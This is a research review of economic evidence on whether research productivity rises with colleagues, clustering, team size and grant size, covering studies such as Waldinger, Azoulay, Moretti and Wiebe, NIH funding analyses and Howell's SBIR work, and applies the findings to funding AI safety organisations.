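The usual justification for critical mass, and the basis of Kenna and Berche's model, is that colleagues make each other more productive. This effect is hard to measure because good researchers choose good colleagues, and because a new laboratory may both attract better staff and help the existing staff. Economists have therefore looked for events that changed a scientist's colleagues for reasons unrelated to the scientist's own work. Studies of these events suggest that researchers gain from their collaborators and from people working on the same problems. There is much less evidence that they gain from other people in the building.

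### German departments after 1933

In April 1933 the Nazi government passed a law to expel Jewish and "politically unreliable" people from the civil service, which employed most German professors. By the end of 1934, German universities had lost 13.6% of their physicists, 13.1% of their chemists and 18.3% of their mathematicians. Göttingen dismissed eleven mathematicians, while some departments dismissed nobody.

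Waldinger (2009), in *Peer Effects in Science*, asked whether the scientists who stayed became less productive when they had fewer or weaker colleagues. He followed the physicists, chemists and mathematicians at all 33 German universities from 1925 to 1938 and counted their articles in leading journals. He then compared how output changed at departments that lost people and at departments that did not.

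Waldinger found no sign that having fewer or less distinguished colleagues made the remaining scientists less productive. Physicists published about half an article a year in these journals. The results rule out, with 95% confidence, a gain of more than 0.03 articles a year from each one-unit rise in his measure of colleagues' average quality. He also found no effect when he counted only colleagues in the same specialism, such as the other theoretical physicists in a department. These groups had 3.5 members on average. In the published version of the paper, Waldinger (2012) adds that even very high-quality scientists did not affect the productivity of their local peers.

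Most of the obvious complications would have made colleagues look more important than they were. The dismissals disrupted departments and probably left the remaining staff with more teaching, and both should have reduced their output. Some of the remaining staff may have taken over the laboratories of dismissed colleagues, which would have biased the result in the other direction. But mathematicians and theoretical physicists, who did not need laboratories, showed the same lack of effect.

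The study is less informative about very small groups, because the dismissals mostly affected departments that were larger than average. Losing a colleague may also have a different effect from gaining one, since those who stayed kept what they had already learned from the people who left.

In the 2009 version, losing a coauthor of average quality did reduce a scientist's publications, by about 13% in physics and 16.5% in chemistry. Scientists who had not published with the dismissed colleague in the previous four years saw no drop. Most of these coauthors worked in different departments. The benefit of a colleague therefore seems to have come from joint work, which often took place by letter between cities.

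These results concern established academics, but PhD students gained more from the people around them. In *Quality matters*, Waldinger (2010) used the expulsion of mathematics professors to study how their departments' PhD students fared. A one-standard-deviation increase in faculty quality raised a student's chance of publishing the dissertation in a top journal by 13 percentage points and of becoming a full professor by 10 points. An AI safety organisation that hires mostly junior researchers may therefore gain more from strong senior staff than the studies of professors suggest.

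### Collaborators of scientists who died

*Superstar Extinction* (Azoulay, Graff Zivin and Wang, 2008) reaches a similar conclusion about location for a later period, using sudden deaths instead of dismissals. It covers 112 eminent American life scientists who died unexpectedly between 1979 and 2003, at 67 or younger and while still active in research. It traces 5,267 medical school academics who had written papers with these scientists, and matches nearly all of them to a similar academic whose own eminent coauthor had not died.

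After the death, the collaborators' output fell by about 8%, with each paper weighted by how often its journal was cited. Excluding papers written with the dead scientist, the fall was about 5%. The decline became statistically significant after three or four years, and output did not recover. Grief or the interruption of a joint project would be more likely to cause a sharp drop followed by a recovery.

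Collaborators who had worked at the same institution as the star did no worse than those elsewhere, but those who had worked on similar topics did worse than the rest. Azoulay and colleagues measured similarity by the overlap in the subject terms that a medical library had assigned to each person's papers, excluding joint ones. Output fell by roughly a further 12% in the quarter of collaborators with the most overlap. This suggests that the star had been supplying ideas to people in the same line of work, wherever they were.

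Unlike Waldinger, Azoulay and colleagues found that old collaborations mattered almost as much as recent ones. On average, the collaborators had last published with the star more than nine years before the death. Stars with ties to the panels that award federal research grants were no greater loss than other stars, which counts against the theory that stars helped mainly by steering money to their collaborators. The evidence on location is less clear, because institutions may have given extra help to a dead star's local colleagues, which would hide part of their loss.

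The death of a star scientist may hurt collaborators without hurting the field as a whole. According to a summary of *Does Science Advance One Funeral at a Time?*, former collaborators published less after a star's death, while people who had never worked with the star published more. Outsiders had apparently been reluctant to challenge the leaders of a field while the star was alive. An institute that gathers most of a field's leading scientists might discourage outsiders in the same way, and this harm would not show up in its own publications.

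### Stars attract other good researchers

Strong departments seem to stay strong through hiring, even if individual scientists do not become more productive when they have better colleagues nearby. In *Bombs, brains, and science* (Waldinger, 2016), losing 10% of its scientists reduced a German department's output by 0.2 standard deviations, and the reduction lasted. Losing 10% of its buildings and equipment to bombing reduced output by only 0.05 standard deviations, and the effect was temporary. Losing a star reduced output far more than losing an ordinary scientist, because stars are key to attracting other successful scientists.

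In *How stars matter*, Agrawal, McHale and Oettl (2017) studied hiring at 140 departments of evolutionary biology between 1980 and 2008. After a department hired a star, its output per scientist rose by 46%. Nearly all of the gain came from people who joined after the star, whose average quality was more than 64% higher than that of earlier recruits. The effect on recruitment was strongest outside the highest-ranked institutions.

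Scientists already in the department gained nothing on average. Those working on topics related to the star's became more productive, while those working on other topics did relatively worse. Agrawal and colleagues suspect that resources moved towards the star's area. They are cautious about cause and effect, since a star may choose a department that is already improving or has just received a large donation.

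If a department's better recruits would otherwise have gone to another department, a 46% rise in its output per scientist hardly changes the total amount of research, so it isn't strong evidence of increasing returns for a funder. Agrawal and colleagues think their results fit this interpretation better than one in which the star makes the whole field more productive. In AI safety, a well-known scientist would add more to the field by attracting people who would otherwise have worked on something else than by attracting people from other AI safety organisations.

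### Inventors in the same city

People in the same city can meet without sharing an employer. The best-known estimate of how this kind of proximity affects output is from *The Effect of High-Tech Clusters on the Productivity of Top Inventors* (Moretti, 2021), which used American patents from 1971 to 2007. It defines a cluster as the inventors in one field in one city. Moretti found an elasticity of 0.0676 between the size of a cluster and the number of patents each inventor filed, so an inventor in a cluster twice as large would file about 5% more patents. Doubling the number of inventors would therefore raise their total output by about 110% instead of 100%.

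That would be a mild form of increasing returns, but it is doubtful that cluster size causes the extra patents. Wiebe (2026), in a comment with the same title, found serious errors in both tests Moretti used to show causation. The first test followed inventors who moved between cities. If size matters, inventors who move to a much larger cluster should gain more than those who move to a slightly larger one, but Moretti's test left out how much cluster size changed with each move. When Wiebe included this change, the effect disappeared.

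Moretti's other test used changes in the number of inventors in other cities to exclude local influences, such as a subsidy that both attracts inventors to a city and helps them file patents. Because of a coding error, the calculation subtracted one city's figure from another's instead of measuring the change within each city. After Wiebe corrected the error, the result was no longer statistically significant.

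Wiebe does not conclude that clusters have no effect. The data sometimes record a move that did not happen, which would make a real effect look smaller. In a blog post, *Moretti replication published in AER*, he describes eight further problems. Correcting one makes the link between cluster size and patenting much stronger in the largest clusters, while correcting another reverses the finding on quality, so that inventors in larger clusters appear to produce less-cited work. Coefficient Giving originally hired Wiebe to extend Moretti's paper, its main evidence on technology clusters when deciding what housing policy work to fund.

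*Marshall meets Bartik* (Murata and Nakajima, 2026) is more favourable to cities. It covers 716 American commuting zones, areas within which people commonly travel to work, from 1977 to 2009. It defines top inventors as the 5% with the most patents over the previous ten years, and counts 9,178 moves by them between zones. Since inventors may move to places that are already doing well, the paper uses differences in state income tax to predict the moves. A tax rise in New Jersey can push an inventor to California, but should have no direct effect on how many patents other Californians file.

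The arrival of one more top inventor raised patenting by the area's other inventors by 6%. The gain was 4% among those who worked at other organisations and had not coauthored with the newcomer, so much of the benefit spread beyond the newcomer's own organisation. This is the best evidence here that being in the same city helps, though it does not show whether people learned from the newcomer in conversation, through mutual friends or by changing jobs.

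The 6% figure is an average over many small places and cannot apply to the largest clusters. The zone containing Santa Clara, in Silicon Valley, received 724 top inventors in 33 years, or about 22 a year. If each had raised local patenting by 6%, a typical year's arrivals would have more than doubled the zone's patenting. Patents are also a poor guide to AI safety research, because researchers publish much of it freely and never patent it.

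### Team size and distance

Researchers who share an employer still have to decide how many of them should work on each project. Wu, Wang and Evans (2019) analysed more than 65 million papers, patents and software products from 1954 to 2014 in *Large teams develop and small teams disrupt science and technology*. Small teams more often produced work that replaced what came before it, while large teams more often developed existing ideas. The difference was greatest among the most influential work. Most of it also appeared when the same people moved between smaller and larger teams, so a preference for small teams among original thinkers can't fully explain it.

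Their measure of disruption depends on what later papers cite. A later paper that cites a work but none of its references counts as a sign that the work made its predecessors unnecessary, while one that cites both counts as a sign that the work built on them. The score is the number of later papers of the first kind minus the number of the second, divided by the number that cite the work, its references or both. It ranges from −1 to 1. For example, if six later papers cite only the work, two cite both and two cite only its references, the score is (6 − 2)/10, or 0.4.

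A longer reference list lowers a paper's disruption score, however original the paper is, because it gives later authors more chances to cite one of its references. Petersen, Arroyave and Pammolli (2025), in *The disruption index suffers from citation inflation*, allowed for this and found only a very small negative relationship between team size and disruption, which became positive in teams of eight or more.

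Missing data also distort the disruption score. If a database lacks a paper's reference list, it can't show that later papers cite both the paper and its references, so the paper gets the maximum score if it is cited at all. Holst and colleagues argued in 2024 that such papers explain the apparent decline of disruptive science over time. Park, Leahey and Funk replied that the decline remains after removing them. Their dispute about trends does not settle whether small teams are more original, and a funder should give the finding on team size little weight.

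Distance may matter more than size, particularly at the start of a project. Lin, Frey and Wu (2023), in *Remote collaboration fuses fewer breakthrough ideas*, compared teams spread across cities with teams in one place, using 20 million papers and 4 million patent applications. In every field, period and team size, remote teams were less likely to produce disruptive work. This comparison uses the same disputed measure of disruption. Remote teams may also form for different kinds of project, such as combining data from several hospitals.

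The study's evidence on who did what does not depend on the disruption score. People in the same place were more likely to work together on conceiving ideas and designing the research, while distant collaborators more often shared later, technical tasks. This fits the German evidence, because scientists can keep up a productive partnership by post but may need to meet to start one.

### One large institute or several small neighbours

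Researchers can benefit from collaborating and working on related problems without sharing an employer. Most of the coauthors Waldinger studied worked in different departments, and Azoulay and colleagues found no additional loss among people at the star's own institution. Two small organisations that study deception in AI systems and write papers together could therefore get much of this benefit, while a large institute whose staff work on unrelated problems might get little.

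The gains in these studies were largest between people whose work was already close, which counts against Resolution's argument that one organisation should combine distant fields. An earlier working paper by Bosquet and Combes, *Do Large Departments Make Academics More Productive?*, gives Resolution some support. It found that French economists benefited most from departments whose members had similar publication records but diverse research fields.

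Neighbouring organisations can also share some of the advantages of a city. Murata and Nakajima's result suggests that ideas spread between organisations, and Lin and colleagues' result suggests that people who can easily meet do more of their early thinking together. A shared office should make such meetings more frequent, although none of these studies compared organisations that share an office with organisations across town from each other.

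A single institute has a clearer advantage in hiring, although much of that gain may be a loss to other organisations. It can also assign people to a joint project without negotiating over money or credit.

The value of merging two groups therefore depends on how much they already exchange ideas. Suppose there are two groups of six, in which each person produces one unit of research alone and each pair that exchanges ideas freely adds 0.1 units. Each group has 15 internal pairs, and there are 36 pairs across the two groups. If the groups never talk, they produce a total of 15.0 units, and merging them would raise this to 18.6, a gain of 24%. If they share an office and pairs across the groups exchange half as much as pairs within them, they already produce 16.8 units, and merging would add only 11%. If the groups work on unrelated problems, the pairs across them may add nothing. The merger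 would then save the cost of a second director and a second set of accounts, but the same staff would produce no more research.

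## Do larger grants buy proportionally more research?

Studies usually find that grants twice as large are associated with less than twice as much research. *Concentration or dispersal of research funding?* (Aagaard, Kladakis and Nielsen, 2019) reviewed 92 papers on whether funders should give large sums to a few scientists or smaller sums to many. Of these, 19 compared grant size with research performance. In 17 of the 19, larger grants went with worse performance, made no clear difference, or brought gains that shrank or stopped above some threshold. The other two found that better-funded work did better, but did not check whether the gains shrank as funding rose.

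Those 17 results have different implications for a funder. If output stops rising, any further money is wasted, but if returns only diminish, a larger grant may still be worth making. One of the 17 is consistent with constant returns. Danthi and colleagues compared 458 standard American heart, lung and blood research grants (median $1.87 million) with 165 funded by the 2009 economic stimulus (median $1.03 million). Citation impact per million dollars was similar, so the standard grants, which were nearly twice as large, had nearly twice the impact.

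Aagaard and colleagues conclude that grants can be too small as well as too large. They suspect that the funding needed for critical mass is not very high, but give no figure.

### The shape of the curve in Canada

Fortin and Currie (2013), in *Big Science vs. Little Science*, studied 374 Canadian university researchers with operating grants, which pay for things like supplies, students and fieldwork. They assumed that a researcher's scientific impact, I, depends on funding, F, through a power function:

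I = aF^b

The constant a sets the overall level of impact, and the exponent b sets how fast impact grows with funding. Doubling the funding multiplies impact by 2^b, so impact doubles if b is 1, rises by 32% if b is 0.4, and by 130% if b is 1.2. The marginal return is always b times the average return, so if b is 0.4, the next dollar achieves 40% as much as the average dollar so far. The function is a straight line with slope b on a graph with logarithmic scales on both axes, and Fortin and Currie estimated b from that slope.

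| Measure of impact over four years | Animal biology | Chemistry | Ecology and evolution |
|---|---|---|---|
| Papers | 0.40* | 0.84 | 0.39* |
| Citations | 0.76 | 1.14 | 0.73 |
| Citations of the most-cited paper | 0.57* | 0.79 | 0.58* |
| Number of very highly cited papers | 0.22* | 0.22* | 0.43* |

The asterisks mark the seven exponents that are significantly below 1. The other five, including all three for total citations, are compatible with constant returns. Funding explained at most 28% of the variation between researchers on any measure.

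A power function has the same exponent at every level of funding, so it cannot produce an S-shaped curve. Fortin and Currie did see a hint of such a curve, because impact did not seem to rise with funding below about $16,000–25,000 a year. When they left out animal biologists funded below that level, the exponent for papers rose from 0.40 to 0.98. That pattern would mean increasing returns at the low end, but the study had too few researchers to confirm the change of slope.

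Fortin and Currie favour small grants partly because researchers with the same funding differed so much that any two of them were likely to include one who did very well. On average, the most-cited paper by one researcher had 14% fewer citations than the most-cited paper from a pair who each had half as much funding. When they followed the same researchers over time, those whose grants grew did not publish more as a result, which is harder to explain by differences in talent. However, all of these grants were small by American standards.

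*Concentration of research funding leads to decreasing marginal returns* (Mongeon, Brodeur and colleagues, 2016) fitted the same kind of function to 12,720 researchers in Quebec, using 15 years of grants worth 8.1 billion Canadian dollars. The exponents ranged from 0.08 to 0.32 with everyone included, which would mean steeply diminishing returns, but from 0.27 to 1.22 without outliers.

The difference was largest in science and engineering. Leaving out 60 of the 3,142 researchers raised the exponent for papers from 0.32 to 0.92 and the exponent for highly cited papers from 0.24 to 1.22. Removing fewer than 2% of the researchers therefore changed the apparent returns to funding for highly cited papers from sharply diminishing to mildly increasing.

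The outliers included the 20 best-funded researchers in the field, who received 40 times as much as their colleagues but published only five times as many papers. Many of them were deans and heads of department. Mongeon and colleagues suggest that they may lend their names to applications while their co-applicants spend the money and do the research. If so, some of the apparent waste comes from crediting grants to people who didn't spend them.

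Mongeon and colleagues also fitted smooth curves that did not assume a power function. Most measures rose quickly up to about 50,000 Canadian dollars a year and more slowly after that. In science and engineering, they began to fall at around 300,000. They also cite work by Schmoch and Schubert in which efficiency rose with external funding at low levels and fell beyond a threshold. Output plotted against funding would then be S-shaped, and general claims about diminishing returns tend to leave out the lower part of the curve, where returns increase.

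### American medical research

The most influential figures come from the National Institute of General Medical Sciences (NIGMS), part of the US National Institutes of Health (NIH). In a blog post, NIGMS (2010) compared the funding of 2,938 investigators in 2006 with the papers linked to their grants by mid-2010. The median investigator received $220,000 a year, excluding university overheads, and had six linked papers. The number of papers and the standing of the journals both rose with funding until about $700,000 a year, then fell.

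The peak can be located only roughly. NIGMS's *Advisory Council Minutes, September 20-21, 2010* (2010) put it at around $800,000, and Cook and colleagues put it at about $750,000. Fundermental's *goldilocks grants* (2017) quotes a later director, Jon Lorsch, as saying that gains were already shallow above $250,000–300,000. Jeremy Berg, the director who wrote the original post, called the analysis preliminary and said it left out money from outside the NIH. In a follow-up post, included in NIGMS's *Scientific Productivity* (2016), he described a plateau and reported a correlation of only 0.14 between funding and papers. A straight line would therefore explain about 2% of the variation in papers.

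Lorsch attributes the peak to the limit on how many people one person can supervise, and to the way running a larger laboratory takes its head away from research. *Money, Time, and Grant Design* (2023) offers some support. It surveyed researchers on how they would spend hypothetical grants of randomly chosen size and length. As grants got larger, researchers would spend a smaller share of the additional money on other people's salaries. The results do not show whether this was because they expected trouble finding staff or because they lacked the time to manage them.

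Aagaard and colleagues report that Doyle and colleagues examined 1,755 grants from the National Institute of Mental Health and found diminishing returns for basic research above about $4.5 million. That figure is the total for a grant lasting several years, while the NIGMS figures are annual. Spread over five years, $4.5 million is $900,000 a year, not far above Berg's peak.

*The NIH must reduce disparities in funding to maximize its return* (Wahls, 2018) makes the clearest claim that returns increase at the low end of funding. Wahls drew on *Marginal Returns and Levels of Research Grant Support among Scientists*, in which Lauer, Roychowdhury and colleagues analysed more than 71,000 NIH-funded scientists. According to Wahls, the marginal return in citations was highest at about $400,000 a year per investigator, including overheads, and only 25% to 40% as high at $200,000 and at $800,000.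 He presumes that investigators below the peak lack critical mass, for example because they have too few staff, but he does not test this.

Wahls used these figures to argue that the NIH should give every investigator it funds at least $200,000 and at most $800,000. In 2017, the NIH had announced a limit on the number of grants per investigator and dropped it a month later. Good Science Project's *Should We Limit the Number of Grants Per Researcher?* objects that the studies behind such limits show correlation, not causation.

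### When better researchers get larger grants

All these curves compare different people, and review panels try to give more money to the better ones. In Calling Bullshit's *The Rule of 21, Part 2*, the biologist Carl Bergstrom shows that this selection can produce an S-shaped curve even if every scientist has constant returns. In the invented example below, each laboratory's output per $100,000 stays the same however much funding it gets, but the better laboratories have larger grants.

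| Laboratory | Funding | Output per $100,000 | Total output |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | $200,000 | 1.0 | 2 |
| B | $400,000 | 2.5 | 10 |
| C | $800,000 | 3.0 | 24 |

A line from zero through the three laboratories rises by 1 unit per $100,000 up to A, by 4 between A and B, and by 3.5 between B and C. A funder who mistook this line for a returns function would expect 8 more units from doubling A's grant but would get 2. The funder would also expect to gain 1 unit by moving $200,000 from C to A but would lose 4.

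Wahls's evidence of increasing returns could have arisen in the same way. If better scientists get more money, the curve exaggerates what more money would do for any one of them, so correcting for this bias would not strengthen the case for large grants.

The graphs' logarithmic scales can also mislead, as Calling Bullshit's *case study rule of 21 part 1* explains. Suppose a tenfold increase in funding multiplies output by 100, and the next tenfold increase multiplies it by 30. Returns are increasing in both cases, because output grows more than tenfold, but the curve bends downwards on logarithmic scales, which looks like diminishing returns.

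*The ripple effects of funding on researchers and output* (Sattari, Bae and colleagues, 2022) followed 10,202 NIH-funded laboratories over time to remove the effect of lasting differences between them. It tested whether each laboratory published more in the years after its funding rose, and checked that it had not already been publishing more beforehand. An additional $100,000 was followed by about 0.8 more papers over three years. More than half of the gain came in the third year, so a funder who judged a grant after twelve months would miss most of it. The average citation impact of the papers did not change.

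Their results also show that comparisons between laboratories can be misleading, because funding was more a result of a laboratory's success than a cause of it. Without the adjustment for lasting differences, a laboratory's papers were strongly related to the funding it received afterwards and only weakly to the funding it had received before.

Most of the additional papers did not have the head of the laboratory as an author. The count includes work by anyone the laboratory had ever employed, even after they left. These people published only about 0.12 papers per $100,000 that acknowledged the grant. An evaluation that counted only acknowledged papers would therefore miss much of what Sattari and colleagues attribute to the funding.

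The study is the closest to a causal estimate since 2020, but it does not settle whether returns increase. Sattari and colleagues assume that $100,000 has the same effect on a small laboratory as on a large one, so they estimate the marginal return but not how it changes with size. The funding was also not random, and they warn that the NIH may have spotted laboratories that were about to improve, which would make the money look more effective than it was.

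*Publication Outcome of Public Funding in Science* examined how output changes with funding, and tried to allow for better researchers winning more money. The number of papers rose with an investigator's total funding, but at a diminishing rate, at least below $1 million. The study found no sign that output fell at high levels of funding, which casts doubt on the decline that Berg saw above $700,000. However, the average standing of the journals fell as funding rose.

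### Centres of excellence

Governments in several countries give large grants to selected groups as "centres of excellence". These grants are more like institute funding than ordinary project grants are, and their results are more favourable. Aagaard and colleagues report that Ida and Fukuzawa studied 374 Japanese research teams, some of them centres of excellence, and found that centre funding was associated with higher output in four of eight fields.

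Langfeldt and colleagues compared the performance of 12 Scandinavian centres in the five years before and after they were set up. The grants helped less recognised groups more than groups that were already among the best. An established group may already have most of the money and staff it can use, so this result is encouraging for young organisations. But the sample is small, and even the less recognised groups had won a centre of excellence grant, so a funder cannot assume that an untested group would gain as much.

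Sattari and colleagues' results seem to show the opposite, because the gains came mainly from large, research-intensive universities, and experienced heads appeared to benefit most. The two findings are compatible if extra money is best spent on an experienced scientist whose group is not yet well known, but neither study tested this.

Other large awards have done worse. Gaughan and Bozeman found no link between American research centre funding and output after adjusting for other differences. In South Africa, Fedderke and Goldschmidt compared holders of well-funded research chairs with similar researchers without them. The chairs were associated with moderate gains, but each additional paper cost 22 times as much as for the comparison group.

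### What a new institute has to pay for

Universities usually pay part of the cost of the research that grants fund, and this alone can make constant returns look like diminishing ones. Suppose a university pays a professor $150,000 a year, and the professor produces 3 units of research without a grant. Each $50,000 of grant money pays for an assistant who adds 1 unit.

| Grant | Output | Output per $100,000 of grant | Total cost, including the professor | Output per $100,000 of total cost |
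|---|---|---|---|---|
| $100,000 | 5 | 5.0 | $250,000 | 2.0 |
| $200,000 | 7 | 3.5 | $350,000 | 2.0 |
| $400,000 | 11 | 2.8 | $550,000 | 2.0 |

A power function fitted to the grants would have an exponent of about 0.57, well within the range that Fortin and Currie found, while one fitted to total cost would have an exponent of exactly 1. *Publication Outcome of Public Funding in Science* explains its own diminishing returns in a similar way. Researchers need equipment and infrastructure whatever the size of their grant, and grants do not cover all of it.

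An independent institute has to pay its senior scientists, rent and administrators from its own funds, so total cost is the relevant measure. It also has fixed costs that a professor's university has already paid. Studies of established laboratories therefore provide little evidence about the range of funding in which a new institute's returns are most likely to increase. Few of these studies looked for increasing returns in small laboratories, and the hints of them in Fortin and Currie and in Wahls are the best evidence available from grants.

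The thresholds also apply to each lead scientist, not to a whole organisation. An institute with $3 million a year and six leads has $500,000 per lead, which is below Berg's peak and slightly above Wahls's. If it doubled its budget without adding leads, each would have $1 million, and these studies would predict a poor return. If it used the extra money to hire six more leads of the same quality, funding per lead would not change, and the studies would give no reason to expect diminishing returns. The studies are therefore more useful for deciding how many people should lead research than how large the institute should be.

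Evidence on whole institutions is closer to the funder's question, but Aagaard and colleagues left it out of their review. An abstract in Marginal Revolution's *Is NIH funding seeing diminishing returns?* (2018) reports that, among American institutions receiving between $3 million and $440 million a year from the NIH, those with more funding produced fewer papers and less citation impact per dollar. An older study by McAllister and Wagner, cited by Mongeon and colleagues, found that the number of papers from American universities rose roughly linearly with their research spending. Both studies compared different institutions instead of following them as they grew, so they have the same weakness as the comparisons between laboratories.

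*The Impact of Research Funding on Knowledge Creation and Dissemination* (2020) reports an estimate that an additional $1 million yields 10 to 16 more articles. Sattari and colleagues' figure for laboratories works out to about eight articles per $1 million, and they put earlier causal estimates at about ten. These figures roughly indicate what additional money has bought in academic science, but they are averages across established recipients, so they cannot show whether an institute with eight researchers would do better or worse.

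Papers and citations also measure only part of what the money bought. *Political Hegemony, Imitation Isomorphism, and Project Familiarity* (2024) notes that science funders pay for student training and equipment as well as research, and Aagaard and colleagues warn that citation measures may be biased against novel work. An AI safety institute might spend a year building a test that AI companies then use on every new model, but that work would count as one paper in these studies.

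## What do first and later grants do for a young organisation?

Most studies of grant size compare recipients who differed before they got the money. Comparing applicants on either side of a funding cut-off is fairer. Suppose a funder ranks ten applicants and can afford to fund two. The second gets a grant and the third does not, although the reviewers rated them almost equally. Any later difference between these two could be luck, but luck averages out over several hundred competitions, so a lasting gap between applicants just above and just below the cut-off is probably due to the grant.

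Economists call this a regression discontinuity design. It works only if nobody can move a favoured applicant across the cutoff and nothing but the grant changes there. The estimate applies to borderline applicants, who may gain more or less from a grant than top-ranked applicants do. It also compares a grant with no grant, so it gives the effect of only one sum. A funder needs the effects of at least two sums to know whether returns are increasing.

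### Small energy firms in the United States

The US government's Small Business Innovation Research programme awards grants in two stages. In 2013, a firm could first compete for up to $150,000 to show, over about nine months, that its idea worked. Winners could then apply for up to $1 million more, paid over two years, for larger or later demonstrations.

*Analysis of the U.S. Department of Energy's Energy Efficiency & Renewable Energy* (Howell, 2019) covers more than 4,500 firms that applied to two of the department's offices between 1995 and 2013. The average competition had 11 applicants and 1.7 awards. Officials ranked the applicants without knowing how many would win, and a separate office decided the number. Firms just above and just below the cutoff for an award were similar in age, location and earlier patents.

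The table combines these results with the venture capital figures from an earlier draft, Howell's *Financing Constraints as Barriers to Innovation* (2014).

| Outcome | Award of up to $150,000 | Further award of up to $1 million |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of later venture capital | 19% instead of 10% | Tiny or negative effect, imprecisely estimated |
| Citations to the firm's patents | About 2.5 times as many | About twice as many |
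| Employees | 19% more | No significant effect |
| Total payroll | 29% more | No significant effect |
| Revenue | 15% more | No significant effect |
| Average wage | 11% more | No significant effect |

The $150,000 award also raised the chance that a firm would earn any revenue at all from 52% to 63%.

The patent estimates depend on the statistical method, and an alternative method gives an increase of about 30% for each award. By either method, the $1 million award achieved much less per dollar. Howell's comparison averages are 12 citations for the smaller award and 20 for the larger one. A rough calculation from these averages suggests that the smaller award added about 18 citations, or 12 per $100,000, and the larger one added about 20, or 2 per $100,000.

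Young firms gained the most from the $150,000 award. Among firms no more than two years old, winners filed about 12 times as many patents over the next three years as losers did. Among older firms, the multiple was 1.75 and not statistically significant. The contrast is striking, even though firms this young file so few patents that a handful can produce a large multiple.

The effect also shrank as firms won more of these small awards. Firms that had never applied before received about eight times as many patent citations if they won, while firms with more than two previous wins received about 1.5 times as many. This is better evidence of diminishing returns than the $1 million award, because the grants are the same size and the comparison still uses the cut-off. However, it compares different firms, and some repeat winners seem to have made a business of winning grants.

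### What the two awards imply about returns

In Howell's results, the later $1 million achieved less per dollar than the first $150,000 on every measure in the table. If returns had been increasing over the whole range, it would have achieved more. A small first grant can therefore have a strong effect in getting an organisation going without this being a sign that further money will achieve more per dollar.

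Returns could still have been increasing below $150,000. Half a prototype is unlikely to persuade an investor, so a firm's prospects might barely change until it has enough money to finish one. Howell thinks the awards worked by paying for prototypes. The officials' rankings did not predict which firms would succeed, so winning an award by itself gave investors little reason to be impressed.

A change in the size of the award, from $100,000 in 2008–09 to $150,000 in 2010–11, offers a rough test of increasing returns. The online appendix to Howell's *Financing Innovation* shows that the smaller award raised the chance of receiving venture capital by 8.6 percentage points and the larger one by 18 points. The effect doubled with 50% more money, which fits increasing returns. It is also consistent with constant returns, which would have given about 13 points at $150,000, well within the margin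 of error around 18. The two periods also differed in other ways, including a jump in applications in 2010, when the government increased spending to stimulate the economy.

The comparison per dollar also overstates the effect of the $150,000 award, because winners went on to spend investors' money as well. Oscilla Power, a wave energy firm, raised $1.6 million six months after its award. If that were a typical investment, a 9-percentage-point increase in the chance of getting one would be worth $144,000 on average. The award would then have attracted almost its own value in private money, and some of the patents and jobs that followed would be the result of that money. A grant that attracts money from elsewhere can be an excellent use of a funder's budget even if the organisation's own returns to funding are constant.

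### Who applied for the larger award?

The estimates for the $1 million award are less reliable, because too few firms applied in each competition for Howell to compare those on either side of a cut-off. She instead analysed these awards as if officials had given them out at random. If officials picked the stronger applicants, the estimates are too high.

Of the firms that won $150,000, 37% never applied for more. From the shares Howell reports, about 12 of every 100 winners raised venture capital within two years, and about seven of those 12 did not apply. Firms were ineligible if an outside investor owned more than half of them. Others may have found the application too much trouble once they had private money. Howell concludes in *Mechanisms and Impacts of Innovation Policy*, a summary of her research for the National Bureau of Economic Research, that the eligibility rules drove away the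 more promising firms.

That is probably only part of the explanation. Of every hundred firms, 37 did not apply, and about 30 of those 37 had not raised venture capital either. Howell suggests that some had found that their idea did not work. The group that applied was therefore missing some of the best firms and perhaps some of the worst.

The interpretation matters to funders because large follow-on grants are poor value if $1 million does little for any firm that already has a prototype. If it does little only for firms that investors have passed over, the best firms may have been making good use of similar sums from other sources. Howell's data cannot distinguish between these possibilities. They show that the government's second award achieved little, but not that the firms had run out of good uses for money.

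They also don't show what would happen if the government stopped offering $1 million awards. In 2012, the Department of Energy spent $112 million on second awards, enough for about 750 more first awards. Howell calculates that spending the money on first awards instead would have increased the programme's effect on patent citations by a factor of about 2.5. She cautions that this is not a recommendation, because some firms might not bother to compete for $150,000 without the chance of $1 million later.

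### The opposite pattern in Europe

The European Union copied the American programme in 2014 and got nearly the reverse result. *The causal effects of R&D grants* (Santoleri, Mina and colleagues, 2020) compared firms on either side of the cut-off for both sizes of grant. Grants of €50,000 generally had no significant effect. Grants of up to €2.5 million increased patent citations by 15–31% and employment by 20–45%, and more than doubled the chance of attracting private investors.

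One reason for the difference may be that European firms could apply for the large grant without first winning the small one, so promising firms had no reason to drop out before the large grants were offered. The small grants also paid for different work, such as market analysis and feasibility studies, which may convince investors less than a working prototype does.

A funder would expect to see a significant effect from the €2.5 million grant and none from the €50,000 grant whether returns were constant or increasing. If returns were constant and €2.5 million increased employment by 20–45%, a grant of €50,000, one fiftieth as much, would increase it by 0.4–0.9%, which would be very hard to detect. The results therefore don't show that €50,000 falls short of some critical amount.

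Santoleri and colleagues also tested whether grants help firms through money or prestige. Some firms met the standard for a large grant but didn't receive one because the budget had run out, and the EU gave them a certificate called the Seal of Excellence. These firms did no better than other unsuccessful applicants and much worse than grant winners. This supports Howell's view that recipients benefit mainly from the money, although the certificate may have carried less prestige than a grant.

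These comparisons leave out any benefits to firms that did not apply. Cohen et al. (2026) report evidence that the Department of Energy's awards stimulate innovation by other firms, so the full return may be higher.

### More funding without better research

For scientists, an early success can lead to more grant funding without any visible improvement in their research. In 1968, the sociologist Robert Merton called this kind of cumulative advantage the Matthew effect, after the verse in Matthew's Gospel about giving more to those who already have.

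*The Matthew effect in science funding* (Bol, de Vaan and van de Rijt, 2018) studied a Dutch competition that gives €250,000 to researchers who have recently finished a PhD. Over the next eight years, those who narrowly won raised more than twice as much as those who narrowly lost, a difference of about €180,000, not counting the original grant. By 2018, 28% of the winners were full professors, compared with 19% of the losers.

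The grant did not noticeably improve the winners' research record. Publications, citations and the h-index, which combines the two, all rose with applicants' rank in the competition, but none jumped at the cut-off. Part of the funding gap arose because losers were less likely to apply again. Only 40% of the narrow losers applied for the next grant in the series, compared with 59% of the narrow winners, and 10% of all narrow losers won it, compared with 26% of all narrow winners. If the winners had applied just as often but had the losers' success rate per application, about 15% would have won, so their extra applications account for roughly a third of the 16-point gap.

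The rest came from greater success among those who applied. The earlier grant may have impressed reviewers or given winners time to write better proposals, but Bol and colleagues could not tell which. The pattern extends beyond the Netherlands. *Largest study of its kind shows that the 'Matthew effect' in science*, an announcement by the Research on Research Institute (RoRI), reports that early winners also do better in later competitions run by other funders in several countries.

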